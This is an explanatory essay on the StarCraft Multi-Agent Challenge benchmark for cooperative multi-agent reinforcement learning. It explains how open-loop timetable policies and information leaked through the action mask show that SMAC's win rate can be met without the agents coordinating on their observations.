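# Underspecified Cooperative Multi-Agent Benchmarks: The Case of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

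## The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and the problem it poses

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. It consists of 14 small battles in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A separate learning agent controls each unit (a soldier, vehicle or creature) on one side and sees only the part of the battlefield around that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the other side. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark because multi-agent research lacked the common test environments that single-agent research had. Researchers mostly tested each new multi-agent method on a toy problem of their own, which made progress hard to measure.

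SMAC's main measure of success is the win rate, the share of test battles in which the learning team destroys the enemy within a time limit. Researchers took a high win rate as a sign that agents had learned to coordinate on partial information. But the win rate measures only how battles end, and *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) later showed that agents could win battles in many of the scenarios while observing almost nothing except the current timestep. A success criterion is underspecified when policies (the rules by which agents choose their actions) can meet it equally well with or without the ability it is taken to measure. The rules of the battles, and the formal model of teamwork they were supposed to exemplify, help explain how SMAC's win rate came to have this fault.

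### One step of a battle

StarCraft players distinguish macromanagement, which covers the economy and the building of armies, from micromanagement, the control of individual units in a fight. SMAC keeps only micromanagement, so there is no gathering of resources or building of bases. Both armies are in place when an episode (one battle) begins, and within a given scenario they always start with the same units in the same positions. The game AI, at its "very difficult" setting, immediately orders its units to attack and follows hand-written rules throughout. In the ordinary game, an idle unit automatically hits back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this for the allied units, so that every allied attack is an agent's choice.

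In the scenario 5m_vs_6m, five Marines (infantry with guns) face six. At each timestep, each of the five agents receives a list of numbers describing what is within its sight range, a circle of radius nine around its unit. For every living unit in the circle, friend or enemy, the list gives distance, relative position, health, type and shield (an extra layer of protection that some units have). The environment can also supply the latest actions of visible teammates and the height and walkability of nearby ground, though Samvelyan and colleagues left these out of their experiments. The list omits both dead units and units outside the circle, so an agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one.

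The agent then picks one action. It can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a particular enemy, identified by number. Doing nothing is an option only for dead units. Medivacs, which are healers, heal a chosen teammate instead of attacking. There are 12 possible actions in 5m_vs_6m and between 7 and 70 across the benchmark, mostly because the number of enemies varies.

An agent can attack only enemies within its shooting range, a smaller circle of radius six, so it usually has to move closer before it can fire. The environment enforces this rule with an action mask, which marks each action valid or invalid at each timestep (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The mask prevents wasted orders, but it also gives the agent information. If "attack enemy 4" is available, enemy 4 is alive and within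 range, and the agent could use that fact even if it received no other observation.

When every agent has chosen an action, the environment carries out all the actions together and returns one reward for the whole team. The example script in WhiRL's *SMAC*, the benchmark's public code repository, does this in a loop. At each step, it fetches the observations and each agent's available actions, submits one action per agent, and receives a single reward and a signal for whether the battle is over.

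By default the reward is "shaped", meaning that it rewards partial progress as well as victory. The team earns points equal to the damage it deals, plus 10 for each enemy it kills and 200 for winning, and the environment scales the total to a maximum of around 20. Researchers can instead choose a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward doesn't depend on how the team deals the damage, so a memorised series of orders earns as much as a well-judged response to events if the results are the same.

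The episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. To estimate the win rate, Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 timesteps and ran 32 test battles in which the agents stopped experimenting and took the actions they rated best.

### The scenarios and their tactics

The table lists the 14 scenarios, with time limits from D4MARL's *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)*, a page in another software project's documentation.

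| Scenario | Allied units | Enemy units | Time limit (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 120 |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 150 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 180 |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | 200 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 70 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 150 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 180 |
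| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 170 |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 180 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 300 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 250 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 150 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 400 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 400 |

Samvelyan and colleagues describe three types of scenario. In symmetric scenarios, such as 2s3z, the two armies have the same units. Some kinds of unit are especially effective against others, so the agents have to discover which teammates to protect from which enemies. In asymmetric scenarios, such as 5m_vs_6m, the enemy has one or more extra units, which makes the choice of target matter more. Each micro-trick scenario requires a particular manoeuvre.

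The most basic tactic is focus fire, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies, then switch together to the next. It works because a wounded unit in StarCraft keeps fighting at full strength, so killing one enemy reduces incoming damage sooner than spreading the same attacks over three. Careless focus fire leads to overkill, where the team fires more shots at a target than are needed to kill it. Good focus fire therefore seems to require that the agents agree on which enemy to target and when to switch.

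In kiting, units that can hit from further away than their enemies draw them into a chase, keep enough distance to take little or no damage, and shoot when they can. In 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range and are strong against Stalkers. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the only way to win is to kite the Zealots around the map and kill them one at a time, which takes up most of the episode, at least 100 timesteps. In corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, which win by surrounding their opponents. The Zealots have to block a narrow passage together so that the Zerglings cannot attack from all sides.

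Samvelyan and colleagues designed the scenarios so that winning would require one or more such techniques. That does not mean the agents must watch the battle to carry them out. Six agents controlling Zealots can form a line across a passage by adjusting to one another, or by each walking to a spot that worked in training.

### The battle as a formal model

The standard model of a task like this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team whose members share a reward and act on separate, incomplete observations. Notation differs a little between papers. The version below follows Samvelyan and colleagues, with one addition, the starting distribution ρ, from Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* For 5m_vs_6m its parts are these:

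- *n* is the number of agents, here five.
- *S* is the set of states. A state *s* is a full description of the battle at one moment: where all eleven Marines are, how healthy they are and how soon each can fire again.
- ρ gives the probability of each possible starting state.
- *U* is the set of actions open to an agent. One action from each of the five makes a joint action **u**.
- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, **u**) is the probability that the battle moves from state *s* to state *s*′ when the team takes the joint action **u**.
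- *r*(*s*, **u**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- *Z* is the set of possible observations, and the function *O*(*s*, *a*) determines what agent *a* observes in state *s*: the contents of its circle of radius nine.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Samvelyan and colleagues used 0.99.

This model treats the six enemy Marines as part of the environment rather than as agents, so whatever the game AI does with them is part of *P*. Apart from observation noise, any randomness (stochasticity) in the task must come from ρ or *P*. Rashid and colleagues named two sources of it in SMAC, both in *P*. The enemy's behaviour varies between runs, and so does the time a unit must wait before it can fire again.

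Each agent's policy assigns probabilities to its next action based only on its history, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. The team's goal is to find the combination of policies that maximizes the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ at the second, and so on.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that, with two or more agents and a limited number of steps, this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the problem's description. The problem is solvable in polynomial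 time when a single agent sees the full state. If that agent has only partial observations, the difficulty is in between, in a class called PSPACE.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) conveys the scale by counting policies. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible observations and acts ten times. Its policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories (one before the first action, two before the second, four before the third, and so on), so there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, which is a number with more than 300 digits. The number of joint policies for a team of two such agents is the square of that.

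A team is worse off than a single controller with equally limited observations, and the size of the search does not explain why. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the difference to the lack of a common belief. A single controller can summarize everything it has observed as a probability distribution over states and plan from that. Teammates with separate histories share no such summary, and each must choose an action without knowing what the others have observed. If a communication channel made every observation public, the problem would reduce to the single-controller one.

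The extra difficulty is therefore present only where teammates know different things that bear on their choices. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identified classes of decentralised problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P. Writing a StarCraft battle in the notation above is therefore easy and proves little about how hard the battle is. A problem with one possible starting state and no randomness still counts as a Dec-POMDP, and a team could solve it by learning a list of moves.

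### Training together, acting apart

SMAC requires each agent to act on its own history during testing, but not during training. Since training takes place in a simulator, the learning algorithm can also use the full state, including the coordinates and health of every unit on the map, and pool the agents' observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent learning, though Amato notes that nobody, to his knowledge, has defined it formally. He treats information as centralised if it is used in learning but unavailable to the agents when they act.

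Three algorithms recur in the experiments on SMAC. QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, gives each agent a network that scores its possible actions from its own history. A mixing network then uses the full state to combine the agents' scores into a joint Q-value, an estimate of the reward the team will still collect after a given joint action. The mixing weights are never negative, so raising one agent's score never lowers the joint value, and the agents can find the joint action with the highest estimated value by each taking its own top-scoring action. This constraint also means that QMIX cannot exactly represent situations in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same time.

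Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which shifts a policy towards actions that turned out better than expected while limiting how much any one update can change it. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected outcome. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines MAPPO with a value function that receives information about the whole battle during training and is not used afterwards.

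IPPO, or independent PPO, gives both networks only what the individual agent observes, and each agent learns as if its teammates were part of the environment. In the version that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested on SMAC, only the network parameters were shared between agents. Parameter sharing is common in all three methods. Researchers often add an identifying number to each agent's input so that agents running copies of the same network can behave differently.

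The networks also differ in memory. A recurrent policy carries a summary of earlier observations from step to step, while a feed-forward policy responds only to its current input. Samvelyan and colleagues compared them using QMIX. The agents did not need memory on 3s5z, but on 3s_vs_5z it was crucial for learning to kite. The comparison doesn't show how the agents used their memory, since a recurrent network can use it to track the Zealots or just to count the steps since the battle began.

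## What a high win rate was taken to show

A recurrent policy could win 90% of test battles on 3s_vs_5z either by tracking the Zealots or by counting steps, and its win rate would not show which method it used.

### When a success criterion is underspecified

A success criterion is a rule for deciding from measured results whether a policy has succeeded. In SMAC, the rule is usually that a team policy must win at least a given fraction of its games on a scenario. A criterion is underspecified with respect to an ability if, among all the team policies that could meet it, some have the ability and some don't.

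Whether win rate is underspecified therefore depends on what it is used to measure. It is a good measure of how often a team beats the built-in AI, and is underspecified only when used to measure something else. The threshold also matters. If policies without the ability in question never win more than 60% of battles on some scenario, a 60% win rate there is underspecified, but a 95% win rate is not.

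A single policy in Π(*w*) that lacks the ability is enough to refute the claim that winning requires it, but other winning policies may still have it. The agents that researchers trained on SMAC may well have used their observations of the battle, though their win rates could not establish this.

A ceiling effect is a different fault from underspecification. It occurs when a criterion is so easy that scores bunch up near the maximum and no longer separate better methods from worse ones. This can happen even when meeting the criterion requires the ability being tested, if every team has acquired that ability. A criterion can also be underspecified when scores are far from the maximum. Adding enemies to a scenario would lower win rates and so remove a ceiling effect, but a team might still win with a more exact list of memorised moves. Ellis and colleagues distinguished the two faults, citing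 near-perfect win rates as one reason to replace SMAC and calling the problems they themselves had found "more fundamental".

Underspecification also differs from exploiting a bug. If an error in a map let a Marine stand where no enemy could reach it, its team could win without a real fight, and the designers would correct the map. A team that wins 2s3z by replaying a memorised list of orders exploits no error. Its units move, shoot and kill as the designers intended, so there is nothing to patch, and the mistake is in what people conclude from the win.

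D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described a closely related problem in supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those predictors behave differently on data from other distributions, we can't tell from good held-out performance how the returned predictor will behave there.

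The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time *D* for which a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the early data determine only that difference. With time in days, the growth rate is 0.2 both for β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and for β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the pair that training produced depended on the initial value of *D*.

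They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of almost interchangeable variants. The predictors did about equally well on British test subjects, but their accuracy varied far more on a "non-British" group, and accuracy on the two groups was only weakly correlated (0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves a predictor's score. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a predictor that ignored it would have scored worse. When a problem is underspecified, the sound predictor scores as well as the unsound one, and something as arbitrary as a random seed can determine which one training produces.

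The comparison with SMAC is close but not exact. D'Amour and colleagues worried about how predictors would behave in a new setting, whereas the question about SMAC is what a score shows about agents in the battles they trained on. D'Amour and colleagues also retrained the same pipeline with small changes, such as a new random seed, and then applied stress tests, evaluations designed to expose differences that the ordinary score hides. For SMAC, one can instead test whether winning requires observations by removing them and training again, as Ellis and colleagues later did.

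### From win rate to coordination

Written out as an argument, the usual reading of a SMAC result has three steps:

1. Winning a SMAC scenario requires agents to act on their own partial observations.
2. A team that wins must therefore be acting on them.
3. A higher win rate therefore means better decentralised coordination.

The benchmark's designers encouraged readers to take a high win rate as evidence of learned coordination. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that the scenarios "aim to evaluate how well independent agents are able to learn coordination". Rashid and colleagues likewise wrote in their 2020 paper on QMIX that the battles "require learning rich cooperative behaviours under partial observability", and they hoped that SMAC would become a standard measure of progress.

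Other researchers made similar claims. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) states that focus fire is no longer enough in 5m_vs_6m, where consistent success requires "complex cooperative strategies" such as pulling wounded units back. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes SMAC as requiring coordinated targeting and "precise sequences of actions" for skills like kiting. That phrase could describe a memorised routine as well as a skilled response.

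Step 2 follows from step 1. Step 3 needs a further assumption, because agents can act on what they see without coordinating. Five Marines that each shoot the weakest enemy in range are using their observations without taking account of their teammates. A team may also win more often because its training was more stable or lasted longer. Inferring coordination from win rate therefore requires assuming that coordination separates the better teams from the worse ones.

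Samvelyan and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that a crude tactic might be enough. They wrote a script in which the whole team attacks the closest enemy until it dies, then moves to the next closest. The script ignored the limits on what each unit could see. Over 1,000 battles per scenario, it won 90% on 2s3z and 81% on 1c3s5z, but at most 43% on any other scenario and none on nine of the 14. They concluded that SMAC requires more complex behaviour than naive focus fire.

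That conclusion is sound but limited. The script is a simple policy that reacts to the battle, since it has to know which enemy is closest. Step 1 holds only if complicated policies that do not react, such as a long and finely tuned list of orders, also fail, and the script's failure does not show that they do.

### Win rates from 2019 to 2022

In the first published results, QMIX was the strongest method overall. Samvelyan and colleagues labelled the scenarios easy, hard or super hard according to how well the algorithms did on them, so the labels reflect difficulty for the methods of 2019, not how much coordination a battle requires. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hu, Harding and colleagues raised QMIX's win rates by tuning it separately for each scenario. The same year, Yu and colleagues reported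 strong results for MAPPO and IPPO.

The table gives median win rates as percentages, rounded to whole numbers. The first column of figures comes from Samvelyan and colleagues, the next two from Hu and colleagues, and the last two from Yu and colleagues, with the stronger of their two MAPPO variants.

| Scenario | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX before tuning, 2021 | QMIX after tuning, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | IPPO, 2021 |
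|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 87 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 84 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 58 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 87 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 56 | 100 | 94 | 70 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2 | 3 | 93 | 84 | 83 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 0 | 93 | 88 | 84 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Small differences between columns mean little, because the papers did not summarise their runs in the same way. Samvelyan et al. and Hu et al. reported the best median from a series of evaluations, while Yu et al. used the last ten evaluations of each run. The runs behind a median could also vary widely. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the standard deviation across MAPPO's six runs was 34 points. Still, differences in reporting do not explain the change on corridor, which went from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory in two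 years.

Much of the gain came from engineering. Hu and colleagues switched to Adam, a common optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights), and reported a rise in win rate of 100 percentage points on corridor. A wider network added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On 6h_vs_8z, they gained 38 points by having the agents reduce their random experimentation over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000. Extending that period to a million steps made training collapse.

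According to step 3, the team trained with Adam is better coordinated. That may be true, since better training can find better teamwork, but Adam may also have found a winning routine that the older optimiser missed. Samvelyan and colleagues suspected that difficulty with exploration, the search for a strategy that works at all, held the algorithms back on many of the super-hard scenarios. A strategy can be very hard to find yet, once learned, require an agent to pay almost no attention to the battle.

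Hu and colleagues also reran several of QMIX's rivals with the same engineering improvements, including VDN (value decomposition networks). VDN estimates the joint value by adding up the agents' separate scores, so the value it gives one agent's action cannot depend on what a teammate does at the same moment. It nevertheless came within four percentage points of QMIX, or beat it, on eight of nine hard and super-hard scenarios, including corridor, where it won 98% of battles. It fell well behind only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, with 43% against QMIX's 75%. On most of these scenarios, a method could therefore reach a high win rate without representing how simultaneous choices interact.

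*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) collected the best win rate published each year for 14 popular SMAC maps. By 2021 most were at or near 100%, with a few around 80 to 90%. The usual interpretation was that the field had largely solved decentralised coordination in small battles.

### Early warnings

In 2019, independent learning had looked weak. Independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately learns the values of its own actions, won 10% of battles on 3s5z, while QMIX won 97%. The gap seemed to confirm that SMAC rewarded methods that train the agents jointly.

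Schroeder de Witt and colleagues challenged that view in 2020 with IPPO, which did not use the full state in training. After 10 million steps, IPPO had a median win rate of 80% on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, ahead of QMIX on all three. An early version of MAPPO, which used the full state in training, reached 0%, 9% and 80%. In later results from Yu and colleagues, MAPPO was slightly ahead of IPPO on these scenarios, so its early failures were probably due more to implementation than to the use of the full state. The full state still made little difference to PPO on most scenarios, though MAPPO had a clear lead on 27m_vs_30m.

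Schroeder de Witt and colleagues drew a conclusion about the scenarios from this. Independent learners are prone to relative overgeneralisation, which means they settle on a safe joint action because a better one is penalised unless every agent chooses it. Hu and colleagues give an example in which two agents choose among three actions and receive 12 if both choose the first, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. If an agent's partner chooses the first action with probability *p*, the agent can expect 24*p* − 12 from choosing it too and −12*p* from avoiding it. Avoiding it is better whenever *p* is below one third, so two agents that are still experimenting can settle on actions that give 0 and never find the pair that gives 12.

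IPPO falls into this trap in a simple game built to contain it. Its success on SMAC therefore suggests that the scenarios it won either lack the trap or contain it in a form that doesn't block learning. One possible reason, proposed by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, is that a battle lasts many steps, so agents may be able to split one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones.

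The IPPO result did not contradict step 1. IPPO's agents still received their usual observations, which on most maps included the last four frames. Although they learned independently, they did not necessarily behave independently, because they trained alongside one another, shared network weights and could adapt to their teammates' habits. The result was about which information is useful during training, while the argument from win rate to coordination is about the information agents use when they play.

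The review by Gorsane and colleagues raised a different concern, about how researchers produced and compared win rates. It covered 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. Many used a single environment, often SMAC, and a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Reported results for QMIX on MMM2 differed even between papers that used the same game version and training length. SMAC's software contained 23 maps, and researchers had no agreed set for comparisons, so they could choose their maps after seeing the results.

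To show how the choice of scenarios can affect a comparison, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data of Samvelyan and colleagues. Across all 14 scenarios, QMIX beat VDN. On a plausible selection of six (corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane, 3s_vs_5z and 2s_vs_1sc), the difference disappeared, and VDN appeared to learn from fewer samples. In plain averages of the 2019 win rates, QMIX likewise leads by 65% to 53% on the full set but trails by 58% to 59% on the six.

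Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol with ten training runs, confidence intervals and a fixed set of maps. These measures make it harder to report a misleading win rate, but they do not establish what an accurate one means. A team that won by replaying memorised orders would keep its score under the protocol. Gorsane and colleagues came closer to this problem when they noted that SMAC researchers usually tested agents on the same map and under the same conditions as in training, which they treated as a risk of overfitting. They recommended benchmarks with unseen tasks, but acknowledged a concern that randomly generated tasks can make progress harder to track.

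## Winning without observations: the open-loop experiment

If winning at SMAC requires agents to act on what they observe, a team that observes nothing should lose. Ellis and colleagues tested this by training teams whose policies received only the current timestep and the agent's identity. They call these policies open-loop, as opposed to closed-loop policies, which act on observations. An open-loop team might have agent 3 move west and agent 4 attack enemy 2 at step 12, whatever has happened in the battle so far.

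### Why a timetable can be enough

When a task always starts in the same state and chance plays no part in what follows, the best timetable does as well as any policy that uses observations. Ellis and colleagues built their experiment on this fact. The proof is short. Imagine a version of 5m_vs_6m with no randomness:

1. Every battle begins in the same state, *s*₀.
2. The team's first joint action, **u**₀, leads from *s*₀ to exactly one next state, *s*₁. The second joint action leads from *s*₁ to exactly one *s*₂, and so on until the battle ends.
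3. The sequence of joint actions therefore settles everything that happens, including who wins and how much reward the team earns.
4. The battle has a time limit and each agent has a limited number of actions, so there are finitely many sequences. At least one of them earns the highest total reward. Call that reward *M*.
5. Now take any team policy, however well it uses its observations. In each battle it produces one of these sequences. If its agents choose partly at random, it may produce different sequences in different battles, and its expected reward is then an average of their rewards. An average of numbers no greater than *M* is itself no greater than *M*.
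6. An open-loop team can earn exactly *M*, because each agent can look up its part of the best sequence from its identity and the timestep.

In such a battle, if any team won once, someone could record its orders as a timetable and win every time by replaying them.

In their 2022 preprint, Ellis and colleagues also required the agents' observations to be free of randomness, but they dropped this condition from the published version. They could drop it because, as step 5 shows, noise in the observations can change which sequence a closed-loop team produces but can't make any sequence earn more than *M*. Agents that share a network still need to be given their identities, because otherwise they would all receive the same input and follow the same timetable of actions.

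A timetable is much simpler than a general policy. For 5m_vs_6m, which has five agents and a limit of 70 steps, a timetable has 350 entries. In Amato's example of an agent that chooses between two actions ten times, there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies but only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, timetables. Finding a good timetable can still be very hard, because with up to 12 actions per entry, the number of possible timetables for 5m_vs_6m has 378 digits. The proof shows that a best timetable exists, but it doesn't show that a learning algorithm will find it.

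### A toy battle

Suppose two Marines stand at a crossroads and a single enemy waits down one of four roads. The battle lasts two steps. Each Marine moves north, east, south or west in the first step and fires in the second. The enemy has 20 points of health and each shot removes 10. Only a Marine that moved towards the enemy is within range, so the team wins only if both Marines chose the right road.

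If the enemy is always to the north, the timetable "both go north, both fire" wins every battle. Marines that can see the enemy also win every battle, so seeing it does not raise their win rate.

If the enemy is equally likely to be down any of the four roads, the timetable has to fix a road in advance. Sending both Marines north now wins one battle in four, and sending them in different directions never wins, so the best possible open-loop win rate is 25%. Marines that can see the enemy still win every time. With *k* equally likely starts that each need a different plan, the best fixed plan wins 1 time in *k*. Choosing at random doesn't help. If each Marine independently picks one of the four roads with equal probability, both are right only 1 time in 16.

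The starts need not be equally likely. If the enemy is to the north in 90% of battles, "both go north" wins 90% of them. The best open-loop win rate is the total probability of the situations in which the best single plan wins. It can therefore be high despite some randomness, as long as the randomness seldom changes which plan wins. In the 90% case, observations could still raise the win rate by up to ten percentage points, because a team that could see the enemy would also win the remaining battles.

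### How the experiment worked

Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop versions of both MAPPO and QMIX for about ten million timesteps, with three training runs of each. During play, the open-loop agents received only the timestep and their own identity, while the closed-loop agents received SMAC's usual observations plus the timestep. Giving both versions the timestep was a sensible control, since otherwise the open-loop agents would have had information that the closed-loop agents lacked. A recurrent network could not get around the open-loop restriction, because the agents had no other inputs to remember.

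Both versions had access to the full state during training, so an open-loop MAPPO team could learn what to do at each timestep with the help of a value function whose input included every unit's position. This does not undermine the test, because the claim being tested is that agents must act on their observations during play to win, and the value function is not used then.

The two versions of MAPPO shared a network architecture and settings taken from an existing implementation, except for the policy's learning rate, which fell steadily from 0.0005 during training. Ellis and colleagues did not adopt Yu and colleagues' changes to SMAC's observations and state, so their closed-loop MAPPO may not match the win rates Yu and colleagues reported. For QMIX, Ellis and colleagues used Hu and colleagues' settings.

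Open-loop QMIX was trained only on the scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. Its results therefore show whether another open-loop algorithm could do better on those scenarios, but they don't independently check MAPPO's successes on the others.

### Results by scenario

Overall, the open-loop policies did significantly worse than the closed-loop ones, but the gap varied greatly between scenarios, and on some there was none. Ellis and colleagues published learning curves but did not list final win rates, so the table follows their descriptions. A dash means they published no curve for that combination.

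| Scenario | Open-loop MAPPO | Open-loop QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | no visible gap to closed-loop | – |
| 3s5z | no visible gap to closed-loop | – |
| 1c3s5z | no visible gap to closed-loop | – |
| bane_vs_bane | no visible gap to closed-loop | – |
| 8m_vs_9m | high win rate, but large gap | good, but large gap |
| 27m_vs_30m | high win rate, but large gap | good, but large gap |
| MMM2 | – | good |
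| 2c_vs_64zg | learned nothing | good |
| corridor | learned nothing | – |
| 5m_vs_6m | no good policy | – |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | – | no good policy |

The scenario 8m_vs_9m, eight Marines against nine, comes with the SMAC software but is not one of the standard 14. Ellis and colleagues also list 6h_vs_8z among the scenarios where no open-loop policy did well, though they show no curve for it. Open-loop policies therefore failed on four scenarios: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

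Open-loop policies also succeeded on scenarios that researchers considered hard. In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues classed bane_vs_bane as hard because most of their algorithms struggled on it and their results varied widely, even though independent Q-learning won it easily. They also classed 2c_vs_64zg as hard, mainly because 64 possible targets give each agent so many actions to choose from, and they classed MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m as super hard. These labels reflect how hard it was to find a winning policy rather than how much information the policy needs.

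Ellis and colleagues describe some of the results generously. The vertical axis of the MAPPO plot for 27m_vs_30m is marked only up to 40%, so the "high" open-loop win rate there was high only compared with that of a weak closed-loop team. The full set of MAPPO curves shows win rates during training, when agents still choose partly at random, whereas the QMIX curves come from test battles. Ellis and colleagues write that the open-loop approach failed on "only four" maps, but they published no curve for 3s_vs_5z, so it is unclear whether an open-loop policy can manage the long kiting that this map requires.

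Three runs are also too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points on the scenarios where none is visible. But one open-loop team that wins a scenario reliably is enough to show that winning it does not require the usual observations.

The open-loop results weaken win rates as evidence that a team uses its observations, more so on 2s3z than on 8m_vs_9m. On 2s3z, open-loop teams did as well as closed-loop teams, so the closed-loop teams' win rates cannot show that they used their observations. On 8m_vs_9m, this is true only of win rates up to the one an open-loop team achieved. A closed-loop team's additional wins may well have come from responding to the battle. The experiment does not show that any closed-loop team ignored its observations on either scenario.

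### The randomness in SMAC

The original SMAC is not fully deterministic, so the proof does not apply to it exactly. The starting conditions are fixed, but the enemy's behaviour and the delay between a unit's shots vary, as Rashid and colleagues noted.

Published win rates confirm that chance affects the outcome. If battles were deterministic, a team following a fixed rule would win all of them or none, but the closest-enemy script of Samvelyan and colleagues won 90% of its battles on 2s3z. Unless the script broke ties at random, something in the game must have differed from one battle to the next. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested trained agents over 32 battles, with the agents always taking their top-rated action. Without randomness, the agents would have won all 32 or none, and QMIX's median win rate on 5m_vs_6m could not have been 70%.

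On 2s3z, randomness made a scripted team lose one battle in ten, but open-loop MAPPO still kept up with closed-loop MAPPO. This may be because, as in the toy battle, the same plan can win despite small variations in timing if it has some margin for error. For example, a team that kills its first target two steps late may still have enough units alive to win.

Ellis and colleagues concluded that for "the vast majority of SMAC maps" stochasticity is either untested or not part of the challenge. The results support this for the four scenarios with no visible gap. The conclusion seems too strong for 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, since the closed-loop teams may have won more often because they could respond when a battle departed from its usual course. Replaying the orders from a single victory in a thousand new battles and counting the wins would measure the effect of randomness directly.

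### What the action mask gives away

A more serious objection is that the experiment's open-loop agents were not quite open-loop. Ellis and colleagues write in the main text that these agents observed no information about allies or enemies, and in the appendix that both versions of MAPPO had access to the action mask, the list of currently valid actions. They do not say whether open-loop QMIX had it too, but the mask is a normal part of SMAC.

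In 5m_vs_6m, six of an agent's 12 actions are attacks, one for each enemy. The mask therefore shows at each step which enemies are both alive and within range. It also shows when the agent itself has died, because its only valid action is then to do nothing.

An agent can exploit this without any other input. Suppose all five Marines rank their actions in the same order throughout the battle: attack enemy 1, attack enemy 2, and so on up to enemy 6, then move east. Each Marine takes the highest-ranked valid action, so its behaviour responds to the battle even though its ranking never changes. It walks east until an enemy comes within range, shoots the lowest-numbered enemy it can reach, and switches to the next when that one dies. Marines with the same enemies in range all shoot the same one, which is focus fire.

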